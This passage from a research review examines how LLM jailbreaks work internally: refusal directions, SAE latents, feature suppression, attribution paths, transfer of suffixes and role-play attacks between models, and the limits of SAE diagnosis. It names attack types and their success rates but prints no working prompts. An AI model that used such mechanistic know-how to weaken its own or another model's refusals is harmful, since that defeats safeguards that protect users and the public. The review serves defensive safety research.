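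The remaining disagreement is partly about degree. Ball and colleagues measured how far the harm signal fell from its level without a jailbreak, while Zhao and colleagues checked which cluster the activations were closer to. In the two-unit example, a fall from 6.6 to 4.5 would be large, but the prompt would still be closer to the harmful average of 6.4 than to the harmless average of 1.4.

The accounts are therefore compatible if refusal depends on a sequence of steps. The model must represent the request as harmful, attention must carry that information to the end of the prompt, and the refusal signal must rise there. An attack can succeed by disrupting any of these steps. The evidence is strongest for suffixes, where blocking one route stopped the attack. It is weaker for persuasion, because Zhao and colleagues used interventions to show that the two directions differ, but only measured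 the directions during jailbreaks. Confirming that persuasion acts on the later step would require restoring the refusal signal alone in those runs and checking whether the model refuses.

Kumar and Ahuja's results fit such a sequence. They copied individual SAE latents from the model's run on a refused request into its run on a successful jailbreak of the same request, until the model refused again. The changes that mattered most were on the words of the request in earlier layers and almost all on punctuation and template tokens in later layers.

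## Is a jailbreak explained by one direction or by many features?

Researchers can switch refusal on or off by adding or erasing one direction, but this doesn't show that every jailbreak works by weakening it. A role-play story and a string of nonsense text might change different features, even if the model refuses neither.

### Do signs of success carry over between jailbreaks?

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested this with probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts of 35 types and ran them on five open chat models. The probes used the activations at the prompt's last token to predict whether the model would comply. Half the examples were successful jailbreaks, so random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

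The probes were more than 80 per cent accurate on new prompts of types seen in training for two Llama models and Ministral 8B, and at least 70 per cent accurate for Gemma and Qwen. Kirch and colleagues then left each of the ten most successful types out of training in turn. Average accuracy on the unseen type was typically below 70 per cent, and many probes did worse than guessing. Ministral, which had no explicit safety tuning, was the exception.

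Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features, though they accept that there might be a universal feature their probes couldn't detect. Another possible explanation is that the probes learned to recognise the type of jailbreak.

On Llama 3.1 8B, the median jailbreak type succeeded 4 per cent of the time and the best 40 per cent, so knowing a jailbreak's type helps a lot in predicting whether it will succeed. Predicting from type fails on an unseen type, even if all the jailbreaks work in the same way.

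Ball and colleagues found that a steering vector from one type of jailbreak restored refusal against other types. This seems to favor the one-direction explanation, but it is also compatible with the jailbreaks having made different changes, because a strong enough push toward refusal could work whatever a jailbreak had changed earlier in the model.

### How many directions control refusal?

Refusal may also involve more than one direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradients to search for directions where adding more of the direction makes refusal more likely, and erasing it stops refusals without changing answers to harmless requests. They tested models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families.

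They found whole regions of such directions, which they call cones:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\} \setminus \{0\}.$$

The $b_i$ are directions at right angles to each other, and any mixture of them with non-negative weights should also control refusal. Every model tested had cones of up to five dimensions, although a cone's weakest directions became less effective as its dimension grew. Larger Qwen models supported higher-dimensional cones than smaller ones.

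A cone alone doesn't rule out a single underlying direction. Suppose refusal depended only on the direction (1, 0). The directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) are at right angles, but each has a component along (1, 0). Adding either would therefore strengthen refusal, and erasing either would halve the refusal signal.

Directions at right angles can also affect each other through later layers. Suppose a prompt has a reading of 2 along each of two such directions, $r$ and $v$, and a later layer adds $\max(0, r+v-3)$ to $v$. The reading of $v$ rises to 3, but if a researcher erases $r$ first, the reading of $v$ stays at 2. Wollschläger and colleagues saw this kind of effect with a refusal direction they found at right angles to the usual difference of means. Erasing either direction weakened the other in later layers.

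They therefore set a stricter test, representational independence, which requires that erasing one direction leave the activations' cosine similarity to the other unchanged at every layer examined. Several directions nearly met this test and still controlled refusal, though each new one was weaker. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing four or more of them together stopped more refusals than erasing the difference-of-means direction. This is good evidence that refusal has more than one part, but the search trained every direction on the same target replies, which may limit how distinct the parts are.

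In the only experiment with prompts that attack the model, Wollschläger and colleagues optimised suffixes partly to weaken one of the independent directions. The direction's measured strength fell substantially, and the suffixes succeeded 36 per cent of the time. A prompt can therefore weaken this direction, but we can't tell from this experiment whether ordinary jailbreaks do.

### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

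Kumar and Ahuja gave up looking for a common cause and asked what would have stopped one particular jailbreak. Their method, LOCA, which they published in May 2026, needs a harmful request that the model refuses and a successful jailbreak of the same request. It then works on one layer:

1. It runs the model on both prompts and records the activations and the probabilities of each possible first token of the reply.
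2. It pairs each token of the jailbreak with one from the original request. Because the prompts differ in length, it repeats or skips tokens of the original until the numbers match.
3. For every token and every SAE latent, it estimates how far copying the original's value along that latent's direction would bring the two sets of probabilities together.
4. It makes the most promising change and runs the rest of the model again.
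5. It recalculates all the estimates and repeats, up to 20 times in the experiments.

The estimate for token $i$ and direction $v$ is

$$d(i,v) = \big[\nabla_{h_i} \mathrm{KL}(p_o \,\|\, p_j)^{\top} v\big]\,\big[(h^{o}_{m(i)} - h_i)^{\top} v\big].$$

Here $h_i$ is the jailbreak's activation vector at token $i$, and $h^{o}_{m(i)}$ is the vector at the matching token in the original. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the jailbreak's probabilities $p_j$ are from the original's, $p_o$. If raising the value along $v$ by one unit lowers the divergence by 0.4, and the original's value is three units higher than the jailbreak's, then $d = -1.2$. LOCA picks the most negative $d$.

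Kumar and Ahuja tested LOCA on jailbreaks from Kirch and colleagues' collection. They counted a refusal as restored when the model's first token matched the first token of its original refusal.

| Model | Where refusal returned reliably | Average number of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Early layers | 6–8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | From layer 36 | 9 |
| Qwen3 8B | Layer 22 | 10 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Layer 10 | 12 |

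Two earlier methods, adapted by Kumar and Ahuja from Lee and colleagues and from Yeo and colleagues, usually failed even after 20 changes. Both average the gradient over all the tokens and choose every change at the start. LOCA also did worse on Gemma 2 when Kumar and Ahuja removed either its token-by-token estimates or its recalculation after each change, so these two components explain much of its advantage.

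The comparison favours LOCA somewhat, because LOCA chooses changes that match the first token's probabilities and the main test is also based on the first token. The first token can also be misleading, since an "I" may begin a refusal or be the Roman numeral that begins a harmful answer. Kumar and Ahuja checked this by having Llama write full replies to 50 jailbreaks after 20 changes, and LOCA still stopped more of the jailbreaks than the other methods did.

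LOCA chooses the change that looks best at each step, so it finds a small set of changes but not necessarily the smallest, and other sets might work equally well. Pairing the request's tokens at random worked about as well as pairing them in order. Kumar and Ahuja suggest that most words of a refused request carry similar safety information, so it would matter little which word supplies the replacement value.

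One of their examples is a jailbreak that told Llama it was in "Developer Mode" and asked how to acquire firearms illegally. At layer 11, strengthening a latent that responds to harmful requests and weakening one that responds to requests for computer code restored the refusal. This suggests that the jailbreak may have made a harmful request look more like a programming task.

At layer 3, it took five changes to restore refusal for the same jailbreak, and they are much harder to interpret. The latents involved respond to things such as website newsletters and descriptions of chemical companies. The last change strengthened a latent associated with harmless questions, which should have made refusal less likely. Kumar and Ahuja think they probably misread that latent. A list of changes that restore refusal helps explain a jailbreak only to the extent that researchers can tell what the latents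 represent.

### Features that a jailbreak silences

LOCA can restore a feature that the jailbreak has switched off, because it copies values from the refused request. Methods that examine only the features active during the jailbreak can't do this, because they usually measure a feature's contribution as its activation multiplied by some weight, so an inactive feature's contribution is zero.

Most inactive features are irrelevant, since about 99 per cent of features are inactive on any given prompt, but some are inactive because other features suppress them. Suppose a safety feature activates only when its input exceeds 1. On a request for a cake recipe, its input is 0.2. On a jailbreak, it receives 5 from the harmful request and −4.5 from features that respond to the surrounding story, for a total of 0.5. The feature is inactive on both prompts, but without the suppression it would have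 activated on the jailbreak.

Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, tried to find such suppressed features. They used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but break down the computation of a model's feed-forward layers into separate features. Their October 2026 study gives each feature $f$ a score made of three parts:

$$\text{CAP}(f) = z_\alpha(f)\cdot z_\gamma(f)\cdot \text{SC}(f).$$

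- Encoder alignment, $\alpha$, measures how strongly the residual stream points in the direction that the feature detects.
- Suppression strength, $\gamma$, adds up the negative input from other active features.
- Safety criticality, SC, is the share of refused prompts on which setting the feature to zero makes the model comply.

The $z$ values measure how many standard deviations $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ lie above or below the average for the features under study. Swain and Dutta intended the score to be high only when all three parts are high, but the product of two negative numbers is also positive. One feature in Gemma 3 4B is below average on both alignment (−0.72) and suppression (−0.68), yet its score of 0.35 puts it among that model's top ten.

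Suppression also affects $\alpha$, because the suppressing features write into the same residual stream from which $\alpha$ is measured. In the example above, $\alpha$ would reflect the total of 0.5 rather than the 5 that the feature would receive without suppression. The score therefore ranks candidates only roughly, and the experiments on individual features are stronger evidence.

Swain and Dutta ran about 86,000 prompts through five models with one to eight billion parameters, then selected 50 features per model that were more active on refused prompts than on benign ones. Depending on the model, 78 to 100 per cent of these features turned at least one refusal into compliance when set to zero. That criterion is easy to meet, but the strongest feature flipped 82.5 per cent of the refusals tested.

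They then compared refused requests with successful jailbreaks of the same requests in three chat models. Of the 30 features they report, 20 became less active under the jailbreak, and suppression increased for 19 of those 20. In Qwen3 1.7B, the activation of the highest-scoring feature fell by 80 per cent while its suppression quadrupled. However, the comparison for Gemma 3 4B leaves out that model's four highest-scoring features, so it does not fully test the ranking.

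Swain and Dutta tested whether suppression causes compliance by amplifying the features that suppress a given safety feature, while leaving the refused prompts unchanged. Amplifying these features to eight times their normal strength reduced the safety feature's activation by 42 per cent, and the model complied with 29 per cent of the prompts. When they amplified random features from the same layers, it complied with 5 per cent. This supports the suppression account, but amplifying features eightfold also affects much else in the model, which may explain some of the compliance.

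### Why restoring one feature rarely works

Swain and Dutta also tried the reverse. In 182 successful jailbreaks of Gemma 2 2B, they restored one safety feature to the activation it had on the original request. The model refused again in only 27 cases, or 14.8 per cent.

They infer that refusal depends on several features together. Suppose a model refuses when the activations of three features add up to more than 2.5, and each activation is normally 1. Removing any one feature lowers the total to 2 and stops the refusal. If a jailbreak removes all three, restoring one raises the total only to 1, so the model still doesn't refuse.

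The experiment is weaker support for this than it seems. Gemma 2 2B is a base model, so it lacks the training that teaches chat models to refuse. Seven of the ten features also hadn't lost any activation on the jailbroken prompts. The highest success rate, 30 per cent, came from a feature whose average activation had risen from 1.3 to 24.3, so "restoring" it generally meant turning it down. The relevant results are for the three features that had lost activation. Restoring one of them brought refusal back in 10 to 25 per cent of cases, which still suggests that one feature is seldom enough.

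LOCA restored refusal reliably but needed several changes to do so, which fits this reading. The two studies used different models and kinds of features, so their numbers aren't directly comparable.

### Following paths and groups of features

If a jailbreak changes many features slightly, we may learn more from the connections between them than from any one feature. In an attribution graph, the points are features and the links are estimates of how much one feature influences another. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (July 2026), Wagle, Uddin and colleagues built such graphs for Llama 2 7B. They calculated each path's strength by multiplying the strengths of its links, then measured how much the 20 strongest paths changed between a clean prompt and an attack. For example, a path with links of 0.5 and 0.4 has a strength of 0.2. If the attack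 doubles the second link, the path's strength rises to 0.4, a change of 100 per cent.

Across 30 pairs of prompts, larger changes in the paths were correlated with successful attacks (0.46, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.19 to 0.72). Counts of suppressed or newly active features were not significantly associated with success. But only four attacks succeeded, and the clean prompts were harmless requests on different topics, such as cooking techniques, so the paths could have changed because the topic did. On another 500 pairs with unrelated topics, the graphs had no paths in common and the measure was always zero.

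Wagle and colleagues also switched off the three features that had become most active in each successful attack. None of the four attacks failed as a result, even though the paper's abstract says that such interventions improve robustness. This doesn't show that the attacks are spread over many paths. If an attack worked by silencing safety features, switching off the newly active features would help only if they caused the silencing. The graphs also cover only early layers, so they could miss changes in later ones.

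In *From Concept-Aligned Tokens to Vulnerable Features* (April 2026), Das, Chadha and colleagues looked for groups of features in Gemma 2 2B rather than paths. They identified words in a prompt related to the harmful content of an unsafe answer, then found SAE latents that were active together on those words. They amplified up to three latents from a group in one layer at a time, and another language model rated how harmful the replies were.

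Amplifying the latents made replies more harmful in 17.4 per cent of about 10,300 trials, compared with 6.0 per cent when the same latents were amplified on harmless rewrites of the prompts. Starting from the single most relevant word worked about as well as using all the relevant words. The effects were concentrated in layers 14 to 25 of 26.

The harmless rewrites show that the effect depends on the prompt, but not that these particular latents matter. Testing that would require amplifying random latents on the original prompts, a control that Das and colleagues don't report. Some of the effective latents also had labels such as weather forecasts and graphics programming, which have no obvious connection to the harm in question. Because the study starts from harmful requests rather than matched pairs of refused and jailbroken prompts, it identifies features that can make replies more harmful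 but doesn't show that a jailbreak changes those features.

### Do the local explanations add up?

Some patterns recur across the individual cases. For example, LOCA's changes shift from request words to template tokens in both models that Kumar and Ahuja examined for this shift. Swain and Dutta found most of their safety features in the last layers. These results suggest that jailbreaks can interfere with many features on the way to a refusal, but that these features feed into a much smaller set of signals near the end.

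This would explain why one direction is so effective as a control, because adding it acts directly on the shared signals, whichever earlier features the jailbreak changed. It would also explain why a single direction is a poor predictor of which jailbreaks will succeed. Wollschläger and colleagues' independent directions suggest that even the shared part has several dimensions, though far fewer than there are features that can influence it.

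The evidence that each jailbreak works by a different mechanism is weaker. Kirch and colleagues' probes may have learned to recognise types of jailbreak, and Kumar and Ahuja report where LOCA's changes fall but not how often the same latents recur. LOCA's changes could also differ between two jailbreaks only because many sets of changes would work and LOCA selected a different one for each.

A direct test would be to find latents that recur in LOCA's explanations of some types of jailbreak, then restore only those latents in jailbreaks of other types. If this brought back refusal more often than equally large changes to random latents did, the local explanations would support a general one. If each new type needed its own set of latents, the case for separate mechanisms would be much stronger.

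## Do jailbreaks exploit useful learned features or accidents of training?

We can know which internal signals a jailbreak weakens without knowing why that particular prompt weakens them. Image researchers had the same problem, and found that some perturbations change patterns that predict the label, while others exploit flaws specific to one trained network.

If jailbreaks work through features that models learned for reading and writing text, the same prompts should work on models that represent text in similar ways. The prompts should also carry some meaning that shows up when the request is harmless. If jailbreaks instead exploit accidents of training, a prompt that breaks one model should usually fail on others, and its effect should have no recognisable meaning.

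### Do similar models fall for the same jailbreaks?

*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell et al., 2025) tested 33 types of jailbreak on 313 harmful requests and 20 open-weight models. It also measured how similarly each pair of models represented 10,000 harmless prompts. Jailbreaks transferred more between models with similar representations. They also transferred more when they worked strongly on the original model.

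Similar models also often share training data and safety methods, so this correlation could have other causes. Angell and colleagues changed similarity directly through distillation, training a "student" model on a "teacher" model's answers to harmless instructions. To preserve the student's safeguards, they also trained it on its own refusals, but never on the teacher's responses to harmful requests. For a Gemma 2 teacher and a Qwen2.5 student, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In two other pairs, it rose by 0.10 to 0.12.

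They then measured transfer from student to teacher as

$$T = \frac{1}{|A_\tau|}\sum_{p \in A_\tau} \delta(p, \text{teacher}), \qquad A_\tau = \{p : \mu(p, \text{student}) \ge \tau\},$$

where $\mu$ is how strongly prompt $p$ works on the student and $\delta$ is its success on the teacher. Transfer rose in all three pairs. With a fixed set of prompts, the teacher's replies never change, so $T$ can rise only if a larger share of the prompts that work on the student also work on the teacher. Suppose the teacher falls for prompts 1, 2 and 3. If the student at first falls for 3, 4 and 5, $T$ is 1/3. If it later falls for 2, 3 and 4, $T$ is 2/3.

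This is the best evidence that shared representations cause transfer, but distillation may change more than how similar the representations are. A student can pick up a teacher's unwanted traits from harmless data alone, an effect called subliminal learning. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (Konig, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) aims to measure this effect. Through subliminal learning, the student might copy the teacher's safety weaknesses separately from its general way of representing text. Distilling from teachers with similar representations but different weaknesses would help separate these two explanations.

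### When does an attack need matching internals?

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) showed that a text attack can transfer even when two models store information differently. Suppose one network computes $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is its activations. For any invertible matrix $Q$, a second network can store $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and read it with $Q^{\top}w$. The two changes cancel, so the networks give the same answer to every input, and any input that fools one fools the other.

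An attacker who adds a vector $\delta$ directly to the activations, however, changes the score by $w \cdot \delta$ in the first network and by $w \cdot Q\delta$ in the second. For example, the first network might store (3, 1) and use the first number as its score, while the second stores (1, 3) and uses the second number. Adding 2 to the first stored number in each network raises the first network's score from 3 to 5 and leaves the second's at 3. If $Q$ is a random rotation in $H$ dimensions, the best attack on the first network can raise or lower the second's score, but on average its effect there is only about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ as large, or 1.4 per cent with 3,072 dimensions.

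Language models behaved much as this predicts. Gupta and colleagues optimised vectors that enter a model directly in place of words, and these jailbroke the model they were made for but mostly failed on independently developed models of the same width. The vectors did transfer among 13 versions of one Llama 3 model that differed in the amount and kind of fine-tuning. The average cosine similarity between activations was above 0.9 for pairs of these versions and below 0.05 for independent models.

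The result doesn't contradict Angell and colleagues, because the two studies use different kinds of similarity. Cosine similarity requires the models to use the same coordinates, which Angell and colleagues' measure can't require because they compare models of different widths. In the example above, both networks place the same inputs close together, though they store the numbers in a different order. A text jailbreak might need this looser kind of similarity, but it isn't strictly necessary, because the proof also allows a $Q$ that stretches the space and changes which inputs are close.

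The distinction may also explain why image jailbreaks transfer poorly between models that read both images and text. In many of these models, a component called a projector converts image features into inputs for the language model, and each model learns its own. Text jailbreaks made against two such models had success rates from zero to 100 per cent on 14 others. Image attacks transferred only when Gupta and colleagues optimised them after the projector. A later version of the study, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, treats the alignment of the models' internal geometry as the deciding factor in transfer.

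### Are optimised suffixes specific to one model?

Adversarial suffixes may well exploit accidents of training, because an automated search fits them to a particular model. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) generated 100 suffixes and found only one that worked on a wide range of requests. They also had difficulty finding suffixes that transferred to other models.

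Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how well jailbreak suffixes transfer among six models. Suffixes from a gradient-based search had a median success rate of 55.0 per cent on the model they were made for and 8.75 per cent on other models. Suffixes from a search without gradients were less successful on the original model (19.35 per cent) but kept most of that success on others (15.25 per cent). The search method thus seems to affect how specific a suffix is to one model. The suffixes also shared more sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents than random text did (an overlap of 0.36 against 0.09), so even those that transfer poorly may have related effects.

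Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for what distinguishes the suffixes that transfer. They used 100 harmful requests and up to 10,000 suffixes per model, and measured how far each suffix pushed a request's activations away from the refusal direction $v$:

$$\Delta = \langle a_{\text{request}}, v \rangle - \langle a_{\text{request+suffix}}, v \rangle.$$

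They also measured how far the activations moved at right angles to $v$. The table converts their regression results into the factor by which the odds of a successful jailbreak change when one of the measures rises by one standard deviation.

| Model | Push away from refusal | Shift at right angles |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4.6 | 7.4 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.95 | 1.3 |

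These figures are for transfer to new requests on the same model. When the researchers analysed the measures together, a larger push was associated with more success in all four models, including Vicuna. Similarity in meaning between the original and new requests predicted success only weakly.

Suffixes made on Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen2.5 than the reverse. Similarity between the models can't explain this alone, because it is the same in both directions. Llama 3.2 was also harder to jailbreak, so a suffix that succeeds there may be strong enough for Qwen's weaker safeguards. This explanation fits Angell and colleagues' finding that an attack's strength matters as well as similarity. We can't tell from these results whether the suffix affects the refusal signal through a feature that is useful elsewhere.

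### Do suffixes carry meaning?

In *Unleashing the Unseen*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) extended Ilyas and colleagues' argument about images by proposing that adversarial suffixes may also be features. They took suffixes that make a model answer harmless questions in a certain style, either as a poem or as a list of structured points, and added them to harmful requests. Some suffixes were ordinary text, and others were vectors that no user could type. The table gives percentages, with style judged by hand.

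| Suffix | Llama 2: style appears | Llama 2: jailbreak succeeds | Mistral: style appears | Mistral: jailbreak succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem, text | 87.2 | 0.0 | 74.2 | 66.8 |
| Poem, vectors | 94.2 | 3.8 | 92.8 | 89.0 |
| Structured, text | 86.8 | 67.8 | 88.6 | 88.3 |
| Structured, vectors | 98.4 | 99.4 | 98.6 | 98.1 |

A suffix with a harmless, recognisable effect can therefore also stop a model from refusing. But the poem suffixes hardly ever jailbroke Llama 2, though they reliably changed its style, so a strong stylistic feature isn't enough for a jailbreak. The model's final activations for a harmful request with the poem vectors correlated at 0.95 with its activations for the request alone. With the structured vectors, the final activations instead correlated at 0.78 with those for the suffix alone.

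The researchers also tested the reverse, adding suffixes made from harmful examples to harmless questions. Some suffixes produced a recognisable style, such as bullet points, repetition or answers related to basic programming. Others produced no style that the researchers could recognise, and they don't report how many suffixes fell into each group. One suffix, which they describe as having a storytelling style, produced that style in only 23.8 per cent of harmless answers but jailbroke Llama 2 on 93.5 per cent of harmful requests. The visible style may be a side effect of that suffix rather than the reason it works.

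Fine-tuning provides better evidence that a style can interfere with refusal. After training on harmless answers in the structured style, GPT-4o complied with 72.7 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 4.9 per cent after training on poems and 0.5 per cent after training on ordinary harmless answers. Structured answers may be closely tied to compliance because people often ask for instructions in steps, while refusals rarely take that form. Zhao, Li and colleagues suggest something similar for the bullet-point suffix.

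Text that people can't read can also have meaning for a model. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) describes three models fine-tuned on unreadable versions of ordinary instructions. In comparisons with the same models tuned on the readable originals, they won 47.1 to 52.2 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent is a tie. This is the closest text counterpart to training on images that look mislabelled, but the experiment didn't test jailbreaks. The models may also have learned much of what they needed from the answers, since the researchers replaced only the instructions. The result therefore doesn't establish that jailbreak suffixes carry useful meaning.

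### An older explanation that fits neither view

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) attributes jailbreaks to two weaknesses of safety training. One is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make the first two goals conflict with the third.

A simplified version of the usual training objective shows how this can happen. It rewards good replies but penalises the model for moving away from its behaviour before this training, $\pi_0$. The best policy then gives a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability proportional to

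$$\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Suppose refusing earns 1 more than complying and $\beta = 0.2$. Training then multiplies the odds of refusal by $e^5 \approx 148$. If the earlier model would have refused one time in ten, the trained one refuses 94 per cent of the time. If the prompt makes refusal so implausible that the earlier model would have refused one time in 10,000, the trained one refuses only 1.5 per cent of the time.

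The other weakness is mismatched generalization, where safety training doesn't cover everything the model can do. A model may learn from its huge general training set to read an unusual encoding, but never see an example of refusing an encoded request.

Wei and colleagues tested 30 kinds of prompt on models current in 2023. The table shows the percentage of 32 harmful requests that each model answered under two of those kinds of prompt.

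| Prompt | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular role-play prompt | 75 | 0 | 97 |
| Encoded request and reply | 34 | 38 | 3 |

GPT-3.5 mostly failed to understand the encoded requests. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play prompt tested, and Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained it specifically against harmful role play. A jailbreak can therefore fail to transfer because the second model lacks an ability the jailbreak relies on, or because its developers trained it to resist that kind of attack.

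In the 20 models Angell and colleagues studied, jailbreaks that assign the model a persona transferred far more often than ciphers, which disguise the text of the request. They infer that personas use shared representations and that ciphers exploit quirks of individual models. But a cipher also fails to transfer to any model that can't read it, even if reading it is a useful skill. Comparing only models that can decode the same harmless messages would remove this problem. Angell said in a talk recorded by Bau Lab (2026) that most current models refuse some of these simple attacks, so transfer rates can also change as developers update safety training.

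In Wei and colleagues' account, a jailbreak can exploit both a useful ability and an accidental gap in safety training. Many models share useful skills such as following instructions and reading encoded text. Whether they refuse harmful requests that rely on these skills depends on choices in safety training, and several companies can make the same omission. A jailbreak can then work on many models because they share the same accidental gap, much as image classifiers trained on the same data can memorise the same wrong labels.

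Evidence from model internals for competing objectives is limited. In *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking*, Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) found that important components of Llama 2 7B attend to the system prompt, the request and the suffix together. They interpret this as the model balancing safety against the suffix, but a component that only combines information from the whole prompt would attend in the same way.

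### Where the comparison with images breaks down

The image experiments were surprising because changes too small to notice could carry real patterns from another class. Jailbreaks aren't limited to small changes. A long role-play prompt obviously has meaning, so finding meaning in it doesn't show that it exploits a hidden predictive pattern. The definition of a non-robust feature doesn't apply to jailbreaks either, because it depends on which patterns a small perturbation can flip.

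Wei and colleagues point out that jailbreaks bring out abilities the developers tried to restrict, whereas image attacks cause errors. An image attack might make a classifier label a dog as a plane, but a jailbroken model may interpret the request correctly and still answer it, as the persistent harm signal in some successful jailbreaks suggests.

An ordinary image classifier learns its features and labels together, so a pattern becomes a feature because it predicts the label. A language model, by contrast, learns most of its features by predicting text and only later learns to refuse. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes safety training as using relatively little data and tending to overfit to the patterns in it. A jailbreak may therefore use features that are widely shared and useful, even if their connection to refusal is accidental. Gupta and colleagues'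 13 Llama versions show that brief fine-tuning can leave most of a model's representations nearly unchanged.

### How strong is the evidence for each view?

The case that jailbreaks exploit shared, useful features is moderately strong for those written in natural language, mainly because Angell and colleagues changed similarity and saw transfer rise. The case is weaker for optimised suffixes. Some have recognisable effects, but these don't reliably predict whether a suffix will defeat refusal.

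Many gradient-optimised suffixes seem specific to one model, as the accident view predicts. But low transfer doesn't prove that a suffix exploits an accident, because another model may have stronger safeguards or rely less on the same useful feature. Nakkiran's image perturbations became convincing examples of bugs only after new networks trained on them learned almost nothing about the real classes.

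Researchers could run a similar test on suffixes. They would collect harmful requests with suffixes that make a model comply and label them "harmless", then collect harmless requests with suffixes that make it refuse and label them "harmful". They would train a new classifier only on these examples and test it on ordinary requests without suffixes. If it did better than chance, the suffixes would have to contain real signs of harmful or harmless requests, because every training request, read without its suffix, has the wrong label.

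## How far can a feature-level diagnosis be trusted?

Accounts of what an attack changes can mislead, whether they rely on SAE latents or on directions found by optimisation. A latent may change only because the SAE describes unfamiliar activations badly, and a direction may control the output through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Researchers train an SAE to reconstruct the activations that ordinary inputs produce. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) points out that this training doesn't guarantee how the latents behave on other inputs.

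Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, measured how unfamiliar text affects SAE latents. They trained a small version of GPT-2 on simple stories without typos, then trained SAEs on its activations. When every word of a new story contained a typo, nearly 30 per cent more latents were active in layer 6 of 8. Jailbreak prompts also activated extra latents in larger models.

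Suresh and colleagues interpret the extra latents as false concepts that the model infers from strange input. But, as with attacked images, the SAE may need more latents to represent anything unusual. Putting typos in 5 per cent of words lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on the MMLU knowledge test from 66.7 to 51.0 per cent, so typos clearly disturb the model itself. The drop doesn't show that the extra latents caused the wrong answers.

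SAEs also miss part of the activations on ordinary text. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that larger SAEs mostly had trouble reconstructing the same contexts as smaller ones, so a bigger dictionary may not recover what a smaller one misses. What is missing can be the part that matters for jailbreaks. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, SAEs trained on web text could not reconstruct a small Qwen chat model's refusal direction from a few latents, though SAEs trained on chat data did better. With the web-text SAE, a researcher could see a jailbreak weaken refusal but find no latent that explains it.

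### How much can one changed word do?

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how easily someone could deliberately manipulate the latents. They used Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, with SAEs of about 16,000 to 131,000 latents. In each trial, an automated search changed or added a single token in a short text, such as a news headline, a film review, or a harmful or harmless request.

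To compare two texts, they list the $k$ most active latents for each and calculate the share that appears on both lists:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|I_k(z) \cap I_k(z')|}{k},$$

where $I_k(z)$ is the list for latent activations $z$. If $k$ is 100 and the lists have 25 latents in common, the overlap is 25 per cent.

Some tests tried to make the whole list differ from the original, or resemble the list for an unrelated text. Others tried to switch one chosen latent on or off. In the main results, for Gemma 2 9B:

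- One changed token reduced the overlap with the original text to roughly 20–30 per cent.
- When the search aimed at an unrelated text, it nearly doubled the overlap with that text.
- The search could switch more than 60 per cent of the chosen latents, and about 90 per cent when the aim was to switch them off.
- It consistently failed to switch on the least active latents, probably because many of them never activate on any input.

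Li and colleagues trained a linear probe on the model's activations for each set of texts to check whether the model's representation had changed too. Each probe detected one broad property, such as whether a request was harmful. After the manipulation, the share of texts in which the probes missed the property rose by at most 4.5 percentage points, and in several cases not at all. The model's summaries of the texts sometimes differed, but they rarely reflected the changed token.

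Li and colleagues conclude that the SAE's description is fragile even when the model's understanding is stable. The evidence for stability is narrower, because a probe for harm can give the same output while much else in the activations changes. Some of the changed tokens were also programming terms that had no place in the sentence. A model should represent such words somehow, so part of the change in the latents may be accurate.

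Their synonym control is more relevant to diagnosis, because people who write jailbreaks usually target the model, not an SAE. Replacing one word with a synonym reduced the overlap to between 66 and 73 per cent, so a jailbreak that rewrites a whole prompt will change many latents for reasons unrelated to refusal. However, no synonym switched any of the individually chosen latents on or off, so a change in one strongly active latent is better evidence than a change in the overall list.

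### When a latent's label stops being true

Li and colleagues studied a latent in Gemma 2 9B that responds to verbs such as "hurled", "fled" and "fell". One of the texts that activate it most is a sentence about a man who hurled a radio against a post. Changing a different word in the sentence stopped the latent from activating on "hurled".

Someone who trusted the label would conclude that the model no longer detected the verb. Similarly, a latent labelled "harmful request" could stop activating during a jailbreak while the model still represents the harm elsewhere. The label describes when the latent is active on ordinary text, so researchers need to check it again on attacked inputs.

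### One concept, several latents

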